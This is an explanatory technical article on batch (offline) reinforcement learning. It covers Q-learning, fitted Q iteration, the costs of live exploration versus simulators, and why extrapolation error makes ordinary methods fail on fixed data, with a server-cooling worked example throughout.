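# Batch reinforcement learning: learning a policy from recorded data when real-world exploration is too expensive

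## Learning to act from recorded data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes the state of a system, acts on it, and receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to maximize its total score. The program usually learns by trial and error. Its errors matter little in a video game, but in driving, lending or medicine, interacting with the environment can be costly, dangerous or infeasible (Shao, 2025, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*).

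Batch reinforcement learning derives a rule for acting from a fixed set of past decisions and their outcomes, without trying out new actions. The decisions may come from people, an existing controller or an earlier program. The aim is to do better than whoever made them, whereas behaviour cloning only copies the recorded actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of hospital patients' treatment histories, where the physicians' choices are the actions. It would be unacceptable to let a half-trained program prescribe treatments to see what happens. Most papers now call the subject "offline reinforcement learning".

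### A cooling unit as a decision problem

Suppose a controller reads the sensors in a room of computer servers every five minutes and sets the fan speed of an air-cooling unit. Google DeepMind (2018) described a system for Google's data centres that took a snapshot of thousands of sensors at the same interval and chose its actions based on it.

The *state* is the information on which the controller bases its decision. In this example it is a single number, the temperature of the aisle where cold air reaches the servers. Real controllers use more. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) uses 50 measurements for the chiller plants of two commercial sites, and *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses around 80 for a server room. The standard theory assumes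 that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next (the Markov property). Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may not meet this condition but still call them a state, as most applied work does.

The *action* is whatever the controller sets, here the fan speed. For Zhan and colleagues, who worked on a room with 11 cooling units, each action consisted of 22 numbers: a fan speed and a water-valve opening for each unit.

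The *reward* is the number that scores each step. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy that the plant consumed in five minutes, so a higher reward means less energy. Zhan and colleagues subtracted the cubed fan speeds, because a fan's power consumption rises with the cube of its speed. A fan at 80% speed draws only about half the power of a fan at full speed (0.8³ = 0.512). They also subtracted the valve openings, and penalties that climb steeply once air temperatures pass their limits. The weights on these terms determine how much warmer the air may get for a given energy saving, so they deserve as much care as the learning algorithm.

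For the example, let the reward be minus ten times the cube of the fan speed. Three invented rows from the unit's log might then look like this:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | fan at 60% | −2.2 | 25 °C |
| 24 °C | fan at 80% | −5.1 | 24 °C |
| 25 °C | fan at 100% | −10.0 | 24 °C |

A *batch* is a table of such rows. One decision every five minutes for thirty days gives 8,640 rows. The rows may come from one long run or from many short ones. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the log.

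### Returns, Q-values and the Bellman equation

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. One policy for the cooling unit runs the fan at 80% when the aisle is at 24 °C and at 100% when it is at 25 °C. To judge a policy one adds up the rewards it collects. The sum is the *return*, and it usually gives later rewards less weight:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

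The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. A unit that starts at 24 °C under this policy receives a reward of −5.1 at every step, so with γ = 0.9 its return is −5.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −51.

The discount factor also sets the *horizon*, which is how many decisions ahead consequences must be traced. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 that is 10 decisions, or 50 minutes of cooling. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 decisions, or a little over eight hours. Luo and colleagues instead averaged energy use over a fixed look-ahead with no discounting, partly because facility managers found it easier to understand.

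A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose the aisle is at 24 °C and the controller tries 60% once before going back to the policy above. The reward is −2.2 and the aisle warms to 25 °C. The policy then runs the fan at full speed, for a reward of −10, and the aisle returns to 24 °C, from where the return is −51. The value of being at 25 °C is −10 + 0.9 × (−51) = −55.9, so the Q-value of the 60% setting is −2.2 + 0.9 × (−55.9), or about −52.5. This is lower than the −51 from following the policy throughout, because the 60% setting loses more later than it saves in the first five minutes.

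The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in the same state. Since this policy always picks 80% at 24 °C, the average there is −51, and the 60% setting has an advantage of −1.5. Advantages are often easier to work with than Q-values because they don't include how good or bad the state itself is.

The arithmetic above used a shortcut. It never added up an endless series for the 60% setting; it took one reward and then the value of the next state. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states this in general. For the best possible policy it reads:

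Q⋆(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The term maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in s′, and γ discounts that value by one step. E averages over chance, since the same fan speed at the same temperature can lead to different next temperatures. For a given policy, the policy's own choice of next action replaces the maximum.

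Anyone who knew exactly how the room responds could solve this equation directly. Q-learning, a method from around 1990, solves it approximately from experience. It keeps a running estimate Q and corrects it after each observed step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the brackets form the target, which is a new estimate of the value based on the latest step. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of the error to correct in each update. If the current estimate for 60% at 24 °C is −50, the estimate for 25 °C is −55.9 and α is 0.1, then the first row of the log gives a target of −52.5. The estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to −50.25.

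The Q-learning update doesn't depend on who chose the recorded action. It uses the value of the best next action, whatever the recorded controller did next, so in principle Q-learning can learn from another controller's log. Levine and colleagues note that loading the log into the learner's memory and collecting no more data already gives a simple batch method, but they warn that such methods often fail without fresh data. One cause is extrapolation error, the error in value estimates for actions that the batch does not contain.

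### Fitted Q iteration

The algorithm from which much of the field descends treats the whole batch at once. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, turned the search for Q-values into a series of ordinary regression problems, the kind in which a program learns to predict a number from examples. It works as follows:

1. Set the estimate Q₀ to zero everywhere.
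2. For each row of the batch, take the state and action as the input and compute the target r + γ maxₐ′ Qₙ₋₁(s′, a′) from the previous estimate.
3. Fit a regression model to these inputs and targets. The fitted model is the new estimate Qₙ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, then choose in each state the action with the highest estimated value.

On the three rows of the cooling log, with γ = 0.9 and with unrecorded actions ruled out, the estimates develop like this:

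| Pass | 24 °C, 60% | 24 °C, 80% | 25 °C, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | −5.1 | −10.0 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −7.1 | −12.0 |
| 3 | −13.0 | −11.5 | −16.4 |
| Limit | −52.5 | −51.0 | −55.9 |

The first pass predicts only the immediate reward, so the slow fan looks better. The second pass also includes the lower reward that follows from a warmer aisle, so the preference switches to 80% and stays there. Each pass extends the planning horizon by one decision. No pass needs new measurements, because each reuses the same inputs and updates only the targets.

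A lookup table is enough for three rows, but with thousands of rows and 50 sensor readings hardly any state occurs twice, so the regression has to generalise from similar states. Regression also handles randomness in the next state, because most regression methods estimate the average target for a given input, and the Bellman equation uses an average over next states. Because each fit starts afresh, the user can make the model simpler or more complex from one pass to the next. Classic Q-learning, by contrast, makes a small update from one row at a time.

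Ernst and colleagues give a bound that can guide the choice of how many passes to run. If no reward exceeds B in size, the policy after N passes falls short of the best one by at most 2γᴺB/(1 − γ)². In the cooling example B is 10, and a shortfall of at most 1 takes 73 passes at γ = 0.9 and 1,215 at γ = 0.99. The bound assumes that every regression is exact, but none is in practice, so it guarantees little about the resulting policy. The estimates also don't always converge. Ernst and colleagues could ensure convergence by using trees that split the data entirely at random, but extremely randomized trees, which lack that guarantee, consistently performed better in their experiments.

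Ernst and colleagues credit Ormoneit and Sen, who had already broken the problem into a sequence of regressions in 2002, using one family of regression methods. Ernst and colleagues had also described the procedure in an earlier paper, but the name fitted Q iteration first appeared in the 2005 article.

### Where the rows come from

Learning from a log is easily confused with related methods that also reuse old data. In plain online learning, the cooling controller updates its policy from what that same policy has just done. An off-policy learner with fresh data trains on everything its earlier versions did, but it also keeps running the fan and adding rows while it learns. If it overrates a fan speed, it will eventually try that speed and see the actual result. A pure batch learner never gets this correction, because its table is complete before training begins and its policy runs on the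 real unit only after training ends.

In the *growing batch* setting, which lies between these, data collection alternates with training. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes it as a series of rounds. In each round, a fixed policy collects a batch of data, and the learner may then update the policy. Each policy must perform its real task while it collects data, so exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain, needs careful control.

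Many industrial projects that look like batch learning keep collecting new data and retraining on it. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data so far, which grew by about 10,000 rows a month. They also let the controller try some settings whose effects were uncertain, so that the next day's data would be informative. Their two live trials cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as field experiments, but not as a broad and lasting rollout. It does not classify Google's own data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller is more than a predictive one, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's. Their results are evidence for learning with daily correction, which is easier than learning from a fixed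 log.

The terminology has changed along with the methods. A 2012 survey by Lange and colleagues introduced the qualifiers "pure" and "growing" to distinguish the two kinds of batch learning. In 2020, Levine and colleagues replaced "batch" with "offline", because "batch" also describes any algorithm that consumes data in chunks, including one that collects each new chunk itself. "Offline" has since become the usual term.

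### Three meanings of "sample-efficient"

Papers in this field often advertise their methods as sample-efficient, and the phrase can refer to three different costs.

One measure is the number of real trials, meaning new decisions made on the live system during learning. A pure batch method needs none by definition, so the measure is informative only for online learners, growing-batch methods and policies that continue to train after deployment.

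Methods also differ in how many recorded rows they need to reach a given quality. Theorists call this sample complexity, which Chen and colleagues define as the smallest number of samples that keeps the error below a chosen threshold with high probability. Zhan and colleagues use "sample-efficient" in this sense to describe their cooling method. Their logs were small for the complexity of the task, and narrow because conventional controllers had produced them. A method can need few recorded rows but many live trials afterwards, or the reverse.

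The third problem is choosing the learning algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate or the size of the model, because different settings yield different policies from the same batch. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that batch methods are not robust to these choices. The standard way to choose is to run the candidate policies and keep the best, but this requires the live trials that the batch was meant to replace. If an engineer trains 20 policies on a thirty-day cooling log and tries each one for a day, the tests take 5,760 live decisions, two-thirds as many as the log contains, and some of the policies will be bad.

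*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) defines the online evaluation budget as the number of policies that one may run on the real system before settling on one. In the strictest case the budget is one. On a standard simulated task, the preferred algorithm changed with the budget, so a ranking of methods means little unless it states the budget, which published rankings often omit. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), many papers report scores after extensive, undocumented online tuning, and the amount of tuning varies between papers. It proposes reporting performance as a function of the number of test episodes, with each test returning the noisy result of a single run, as it would on a real machine. Simulated benchmarks hide the expense of real-world testing because a simulated test costs almost nothing. For a hospital or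 a power plant the budget may well be one, and the recorded data must then be used to choose among candidate policies as well as to train them.

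## Deciding whether trial and error costs too much

A team has to choose between exploring on the live system and learning from existing records before it chooses an algorithm. Through experiments, the team can learn what happens after actions that nobody has taken, which it can't learn from the records. Some of those actions will turn out badly, so the decision depends on how much harm they can do.

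### What a bad trial costs

The strictest limits apply where a trial can harm people. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (WMA, 1964, last revised in 2024) bars researchers from starting a study on people unless they are confident that they have adequately assessed the risks and can manage them. Under the US federal *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (eCFR), an ethics board may approve a study only if its procedures do not expose subjects to unnecessary risk, and researchers should, where appropriate, use procedures that the subjects are undergoing anyway. Unrestricted exploration could not meet these conditions, but randomised clinical trials can, because they compare a few treatments that physicians already consider acceptable.

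Even mild harm can end learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses phone apps that learn when to send people health advice. Badly chosen messages burden users, and a user who deletes the app supplies no more data.

Damage and ordinary wear to equipment also limit trial and error. In a particle accelerator, a badly steered beam can knock magnets out of their superconducting state, damage vacuum parts or make the surrounding material radioactive, as Anzalone (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays video games by moving a real joystick. Weeks of testing wore out the plastic gears in its motors, and then its jerky movements wore out the joystick.

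Failed attempts also use up experimental time. Accelerator laboratories allocate beam time in shifts, so every training step displaces other work. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured the time lost to failures on a cheap robot arm. The arm repeatedly moved a cube into a tray and back, and a log recorded the time, joint travel and human help each attempt took. In a ten-minute pilot session, failures took 56% of the execution time, because a failed attempt ran to the 48-second limit while a success took 18 to 40 seconds. In later sessions, the share was 27% under one scheduling rule and 36% under another, but the difference was not statistically significant. These policies had already learned from demonstrations, so an untrained policy would presumably waste more time.

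Experimenting can reduce a system's output even when it doesn't damage the system. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues at Meta (2023) warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* that even a slightly sub-optimal policy for bidding in advertising auctions can lose millions of dollars within hours. They therefore trained their policy offline, on data from the existing bidding rule, run with a little random variation.

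Slow feedback makes exploration take longer, whether or not exploring is dangerous. Javed and colleagues' robot runs at 30 frames a second, so it makes a million decisions in about nine hours. A single cooling unit that acts every five minutes would need nine and a half years to make as many. If a medical treatment takes three months to show its effect, ten successive rounds of trial and revision take two and a half years, however many patients take part.

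### The arithmetic of random actions

Suppose an industrial controller makes 1,000,000 decisions while it learns and picks 1% of its actions at random. That gives 10,000 exploratory actions. If one in 500 of them forces an emergency shutdown, the controller will cause about 20 shutdowns. At $50,000 per shutdown, exploration costs about $1 million, or an average of $100 per exploratory action.

Exploring less is cheaper but teaches less. The table assumes that the random actions spread evenly over 1,000 combinations of operating condition and setting.

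| Random share | Exploratory actions | Expected trips | Expected cost | Chance of at least one trip | Tries per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 | $1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 | $100,000 | 86% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.2 | $10,000 | 18% | 0.1 |

How much an engineer learns from spending the $1 million depends on how the risk is spread across the combinations. If two of the 1,000 combinations always trip the equipment and the rest are safe, one trip is enough to identify each of them, and the other 18 trips add no information. An engineer who knew the machine well enough to rule out those two combinations beforehand would save the whole $1 million. If every combination instead carries the same 1-in-500 risk, ten tries of a combination will usually produce no trip, and no combination is safer than the others.

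The calculation should also include the gain from a better policy. If the new controller saves $200,000 a year, the exploration takes five years to pay for itself. Meta's figures are much more favourable. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, randomly varying the bids lowered performance by about half a percent for two weeks, which was near the platform's limit. The retrained bidding rule then improved performance by 0.16% and 0.17% in two live tests. If the percentages are comparable, the gain covers the loss in about six weeks. In practice it would take less time, because the data collection affected only a fraction of the traffic.

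Such calculations make sense when money can repair the damage, but not for a dosing program that kills one patient in 500. No hospital would run that program, whatever its average benefit.

### Why a penalty does not prevent the first accident

Subtracting the $50,000 from the reward teaches the learner to avoid trips only after some have occurred, because the penalty enters the Q-learning update only through a step with a trip. Until then, the Q-value estimate for a dangerous setting reflects the ordinary rewards and may be high. Even after the first trip, a single update corrects the estimate only in part. The controller in the example also chooses 1% of its actions at random, without using the estimates, so it would still cause about 20 trips even if the penalty were a billion dollars.

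*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes this difficulty under the heading "Safe Exploration". Common methods either choose exploratory actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and neither approach is designed to avoid danger. Methods that follow one exploratory plan for a long time could do more harm, because a consistently bad plan can be worse than scattered random actions. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to identify the safer option. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

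Engineers often supply such knowledge as a fixed rule. They can program a helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Javed and colleagues gave their robot a "reflex" that briefly cuts a motor's torque when its current exceeds a threshold. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but probably no one could list every way in which a program might damage a power grid.

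Work on real infrastructure has confirmed the limits of penalties. Anzalone argues that accelerator limits cannot be treated as soft penalties, since a single violation may do irreversible damage, but finds that most accelerator studies have relied on penalties and on clipping actions to a safe range. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that only encourage a policy to respect limits, such as penalties, from those that correct or block an unsafe action before it takes effect. The second group offers stronger guarantees in theory, but only if the model of the grid is accurate. To prevent its first accident, a learner needs information from a source other than its own accidents, such as an engineer's rule, a simulator, a demonstration or a record of what happened to someone else.

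### Training in a simulator

In a good simulator, a policy can fail any number of times at almost no cost. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), a roboticist's essay, lists the standard arguments for simulation: experiments are easier to reproduce, safety during learning is less of a concern, and nobody has to maintain thousands of robots that wear down at different rates. Simulation can also match live training. At AWAKE, an experiment at the CERN physics laboratory, a policy trained only in simulation performed as well as one trained on the real machine, correcting the beam's path within one or two steps.

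Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects simulation to become the most successful approach in robotics. Vedder compares robots with language models, which learned first by imitating text and then by reinforcement learning on tasks. Robots that have only learned by imitation are still unreliable, and people cannot keep correcting them by hand on every new task. Vedder therefore proposes to recreate real settings in conventional simulators, improve the policies there and transfer them back to real robots. This is an agenda for future work, but simulations are becoming less work to build. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, discusses research in which coding agents set up the simulated environments and write the reward functions. O'Shei cautions that the policies then fit the simulator's assumptions instead of the friction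 and sensor noise of real hardware, so someone still has to test them on real robots.

In early experiments with a research robot described in *The Open Ant* (2026), policies exploited errors in the simulator and earned high rewards for movements that the physical robot could not reproduce. Javed and colleagues tested policies from one joystick robot on another and found that even small differences between training and deployment can significantly degrade performance. A simulator usually differs from the physical robot much more than a second robot of the same design does.

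Some well-known successes avoid the problem because the policy is used in the same simulator it trained in. Gazi and colleagues cite the program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation, with no risk of real crashes. Its races also took place in the game, so the result shows how far a program can get with unlimited practice, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a policy could move from a simulator to a real car.

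A simulator may also leave out other people's reactions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Alibaba trained a bidding program in a simulator that was built from complete auction logs and processed 200 billion auctions in about two hours. In live tests, the program raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% for ten advertisers whose keywords did not overlap. The gain was only 6% among a thousand competing advertisers, because the program did not account for the competition between them.

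Simulators are hardest to justify where the system drifts or nobody can describe it well. Temperature and radiation damage change an accelerator, for example, while its simulator stays the same. Su and colleagues warn that errors in the simulated dynamics of a power grid can lead to unsafe actions. There is often no simulator of human behaviour good enough to replace extensive contact with real people. Anzalone suggests that a model learned from operating data can be used where no reliable simulator exists, and researchers have done this with fusion reactors. Training in such a model is itself a form of batch learning, and the quality of the records limits how good the model can be.

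### Imitation and guarded exploration

Plain imitation is the simplest way to use recorded data. It needs no reward and no estimate of long-run consequences, so there is less to get wrong, and it is a sensible choice when the recorded experts perform well enough. However, it usually does no better than whoever made the decisions, and it handles situations missing from the demonstrations badly. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm could place the cube when it started from the pose used in the demonstrations, but it failed all five attempts when each began where the last had ended. Returning the arm to the starting pose between attempts fixed the problem. More demonstrations would not necessarily have helped. A policy trained on 43 demonstrations within a small area succeeded in all ten trials there, while an earlier policy trained on 51 spread over a wider area succeeded in only eight of twenty.

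Guarded exploration keeps the live trials but restricts them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests letting the learner act freely wherever even the worst action is recoverable, as when a drone flies high enough for a person or another program to rescue it. The learner can also explore wherever a trusted policy could recover, so a drone may dive towards the ground as long as that policy can still pull it out of the dive. Both ideas depend on knowing where recovery is possible, which requires a model or long experience of the system.

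A person can also watch the robot during training and take over when necessary. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, observe that such supervision makes learning safer and faster, but that fatigue, delays and cost limit how long training can last. Other researchers want to automate the intervention. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that simulated robots fell less often during training when a recovery policy could intervene, but adds that real robots would still need human supervision and emergency stops.

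Live training works well when the task is small and the limits are clear. The AWAKE team also trained a controller from scratch on the real beamline. With eleven quantities to adjust, training took about 350 iterations, or half an hour of beam time. The software reset the episode whenever an action broke an operating limit, which was evidently enough, though it did not guarantee safety. Assembling and checking a batch for such a task could easily take longer than half an hour. Live training is far less suited to power grids. Su and colleagues found little training on real energy systems, and most of it was in buildings, where the risks are low.

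### When failures cost only computing time

Trial and error costs much less when a language model learns mathematics or programming by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem and receives a score for its answer. A wrong proof, or a program that crashes in a sealed test environment, does no harm. If each attempt uses one cent's worth of computing, 10,000 failures cost $100, compared with $1 million for the exploratory actions in the plant example.

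The next attempt can also start immediately from a clean state. A robot first has to undo what it just did, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that this may take a separate reset policy or a person.

Under these conditions, fresh trials are better than old ones because they expose the current model's mistakes, whereas a fixed collection of answers shows the mistakes of whoever wrote them. Vedder argues that imitation alone rewards a confident guess, because the guess often resembles the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that asserts something false and cannot correct itself scores badly. Vedder says most of the computing power used to train language models now goes into this kind of practice. The preference for fresh trials depends on automatic checking as much as on failures doing little harm. If an expert had to judge every answer, experts'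 time would limit the number of trials, as beam time does at an accelerator.

### When a batch is the right choice

Learning from a batch of recorded data makes sense when live mistakes are expensive or feedback is slow, no trustworthy simulator exists, and the system already produces detailed records of many similar decisions. Those decisions also need to affect what happens later; if they don't, simpler prediction methods are enough. The existing policy must also leave room for improvement, because a learned policy adds risk for little benefit where a conventional optimizer already captures most of the available value. The data centre where Zhan and colleagues got their logs fits this description well because its cooling system had run for a long time and overheated servers are costly.

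Learning from recorded data only postpones the risk of trial and error, because the first live run of the new policy is still a trial. This may explain why the confirmed deployments of reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* come mostly from settings where mistakes are limited and reversible, even though batch learning is most attractive where mistakes are worst. The survey found no confirmed deployments in healthcare, and no production system that gives a standard batch learner sole, unrestricted control. Meta discarded its neural networks after training and kept only new parameter values for the bidding rule it already trusted. Batch learning is therefore a better choice where the old controller can take over if the new policy performs badly.

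Some records cannot support a new policy. Records of rare or one-off decisions contain too little to learn from. The survey also warns against logs that omit the probability of each recorded action. This omission is a serious problem for methods that reweight the data, but some methods, such as fitted Q iteration, do not use those probabilities. A more basic problem arises when a controller always does the same thing in the same situation. If a cooling unit has run its fan at 80% every time the aisle was at 24 °C, its log cannot show what 60% would have done, however many years it covers. Small, deliberate variations can supply the missing data where the operator can tolerate them. YouTube gained 0.07% in watch time by training its recommender on data that included a 5% slice of exploratory traffic, compared with training on the same amount of data without exploration.

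## Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed batch

Q-learning tends to choose actions that are missing from the log, whereas a cautious learner would keep to the recorded ones.

Ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed batch because its update takes a maximum over every action the controller could take, including actions that never appear in the log. The regression model has to extrapolate the values of those actions, and some of its estimates are too high. The maximum selects the highest estimate, and the update spreads the error to the values of states and actions that do appear in the log. There are no new trials to correct it.

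### How a guess switches off the fan

The three-row cooling log is enough to produce the failure. The earlier fitted Q iteration calculation excluded unrecorded actions. Suppose instead that the controller may choose any fan speed from 0 to 100%, and that the regression model is a straight line predicting value from fan speed alone.

On the first pass, the line is fitted to rewards of −2.2 at 60%, −5.1 at 80% and −10.0 at 100%. The best fit rises as the fan slows down, and at 0% it predicts a reward of +9.8, which is impossible because no reward in the example can exceed 0. On the second pass, the maximum selects the switched-off fan in every next state, which raises all three targets by almost 9. Later passes repeat the mistake. The estimate for the switched-off fan climbs towards 98, which also raises the estimates for the recorded actions. The 60% setting at 24 °C, worth −52.5 in the earlier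 calculation, ends up with an estimate near +87. The resulting policy keeps the fan off.

The trees that Ernst and colleagues used would not make this error, because a tree predicts an average of targets it has already seen. But a tree would still give a switched-off fan about the same value as the slowest recorded setting, with no evidence that the two are alike. Common neural networks behave more like the straight line. They become linear for very large inputs, as Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*.

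### The luckiest of many guesses

Q-learning can choose the wrong action even when its value estimates are right on average, because it picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the log records one action in some state, and the learner correctly estimates its value as 1. Ten other actions are unrecorded and worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of these estimates has only a 16% chance of exceeding 1, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54 and exceeds 1 in 82% of cases. In those cases, the learner chooses an action worth 0 over the recorded one because it overestimates that action's value.

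With 100 unrecorded actions, the largest estimate averages about 2.5. Real controllers often have many more actions to choose from. Zhan and colleagues' server-room controller sets 22 numbers at once, and even two levels for each would give over four million combinations. Estimates for similar actions tend to have similar errors, so in practice the overestimate grows more slowly than it would if the errors were independent.

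### How the error grows

The Bellman update carries the error from state to state. Suppose each update overestimates the value of the next state by an additional e = 0.1. The first update discounts this bias, leaving an error of γe. The second adds another 0.1 to that error and discounts the sum, giving γe + γ²e. With more updates, the error approaches γe/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this limit is 9.9, or 99 times the bias added by each update, and the error reaches half of it after 69 updates. For γ = 0.9, the limit is only 0.9.

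Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, state the general relation. In words:

total error after this update ≤ new error from this update + γ × largest expected error at the next step

Training reduces the new error only for recorded actions, because the log has no outcomes for the others. Kim and Lee note in *Frictional Q-Learning* (2026) that even for methods that keep the policy close to the data, the theoretical upper bound on extrapolation error grows with 1/(1 − γ)². That factor is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, though actual errors may be far below the bound.

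Errors accumulate over long horizons even when no action is missing from the data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated combination lock, a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one of two actions leads forward and the other leads back to the start. The data covered every state and action evenly, but an ordinary Q-learner's errors still grew with the distance from the goal. A learner that added up 64 recorded rewards before relying on an estimate had much smaller errors. In a harder simulated task with eight cubes, all the standard methods failed completely even with a billion recorded steps.

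Sometimes the estimates never level off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-state example from 1997. The first state leads to the second, and all rewards are zero. The model has a single weight w and estimates the value of the first state as w and the second as 2w, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose the batch contains only the step from the first state to the second, with γ = 0.9 and w starting at 1. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Fitting it raises w to 1.8, which raises the value of the second state to 3.6 and the next target to 3.24. After ten passes, w is 357.

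Yue and colleagues found the same feedback in neural networks and called it self-excitation. Raising the estimate for a recorded action also raises the estimate for an extreme, unrecorded one, sometimes by more, so the training target can rise faster than the estimate. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to predict that training would break down at step 605, and it did. Their analysis leaves out a common safeguard, in which a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the targets. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) proves by example that Q-values can grow to infinity even if the batch contains every step along the best paths, but it does not show how often this happens.

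### The experiments that exposed the problem

The term "extrapolation error" comes from *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019), which attributes the error to three related causes. The batch may contain nothing similar to the action. It may contain the action but too few of its possible outcomes, as when a cooling unit ran at 60% only on cold nights. Or the action may be so rare that the regression, which weights every row equally, fits it badly.

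Their experiments used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces. DDPG trains one neural network to estimate Q-values and a second to output the action that the first rates highest. In the main experiments, it had to learn to control a simulated hopping robot from three kinds of batch:

| Batch | How the data arose | Result for the batch learner |
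|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything a DDPG learner did in a million steps, with a lot of random variation added to its actions | Unstable value estimates and poor performance |
| Concurrent | The experience of a DDPG learner, shared with the batch learner as both trained | Much worse than the learner that chose the actions, in every trial |
| Imitation | A million steps by a trained expert | Soon left the expert's actions, and its value estimates diverged |

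The concurrent result was surprising because both learners used the same algorithm and the same data, yet only one succeeded. The data were evidently good enough to learn from, but only the successful learner chose the actions. When it overrated an action, it tended to try it, and the result went into the shared data. The other learner had different errors and no way to test them. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that overestimates can even help an online learner by leading it to explore. Their paper proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) as a remedy, which keeps the learner close to recorded actions.

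Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari video games with a version of DQN (deep Q-network), which applies Q-learning with a neural network. The passive learner again generally failed. They also copied a trained player, froze the original and continued to train the copy on data from the original's play. The copy played well at first but soon got worse in all but the easiest games.

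Ostrovski and colleagues also tested whether the passive learner failed because the update compounded its errors. When it received its targets from the successful learner, its overestimation disappeared, but it still played almost as badly. They conclude that the root cause is the neural network generalising wrongly to actions that are rare in the data, and that the update only amplifies the failure. Small errors are enough if they change which action looks best. Fresh experience helped much more than the change of targets. The gap between the learners shrank substantially when 10–20% of the training data came from the passive learner's own play, and vanished at 50%.

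### Evidence that ordinary methods can work

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, seemed to contradict these findings. They recorded online DQN agents throughout training on 60 Atari games, collecting 50 million steps per game, then trained new learners on the recordings alone, with no special protection against unrecorded actions. Scores were scaled so that random play was 0% and the fully trained online DQN was 100%. The original DQN reached a median of 83%. QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average, reached 119%. REM (random ensemble mixture), which trains on randomly weighted averages of many value estimates, reached 124% and beat the online DQN on 49 of the 60 games.

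Agarwal and colleagues also repeated a version of the final-buffer experiment on three simulated robots. DDPG did poorly again, but TD3, a newer algorithm that uses the lower of two value estimates, clearly outperformed it and roughly matched BCQ. So some of the failure in 2018 came from the choice of algorithm.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) tested DQN, QR-DQN and REM on nine Atari games, using 10 million steps recorded from a single, partly trained DQN player that made some random moves. All three methods did poorly. Even QR-DQN, the best of them, generally scored below the player that had produced the data.

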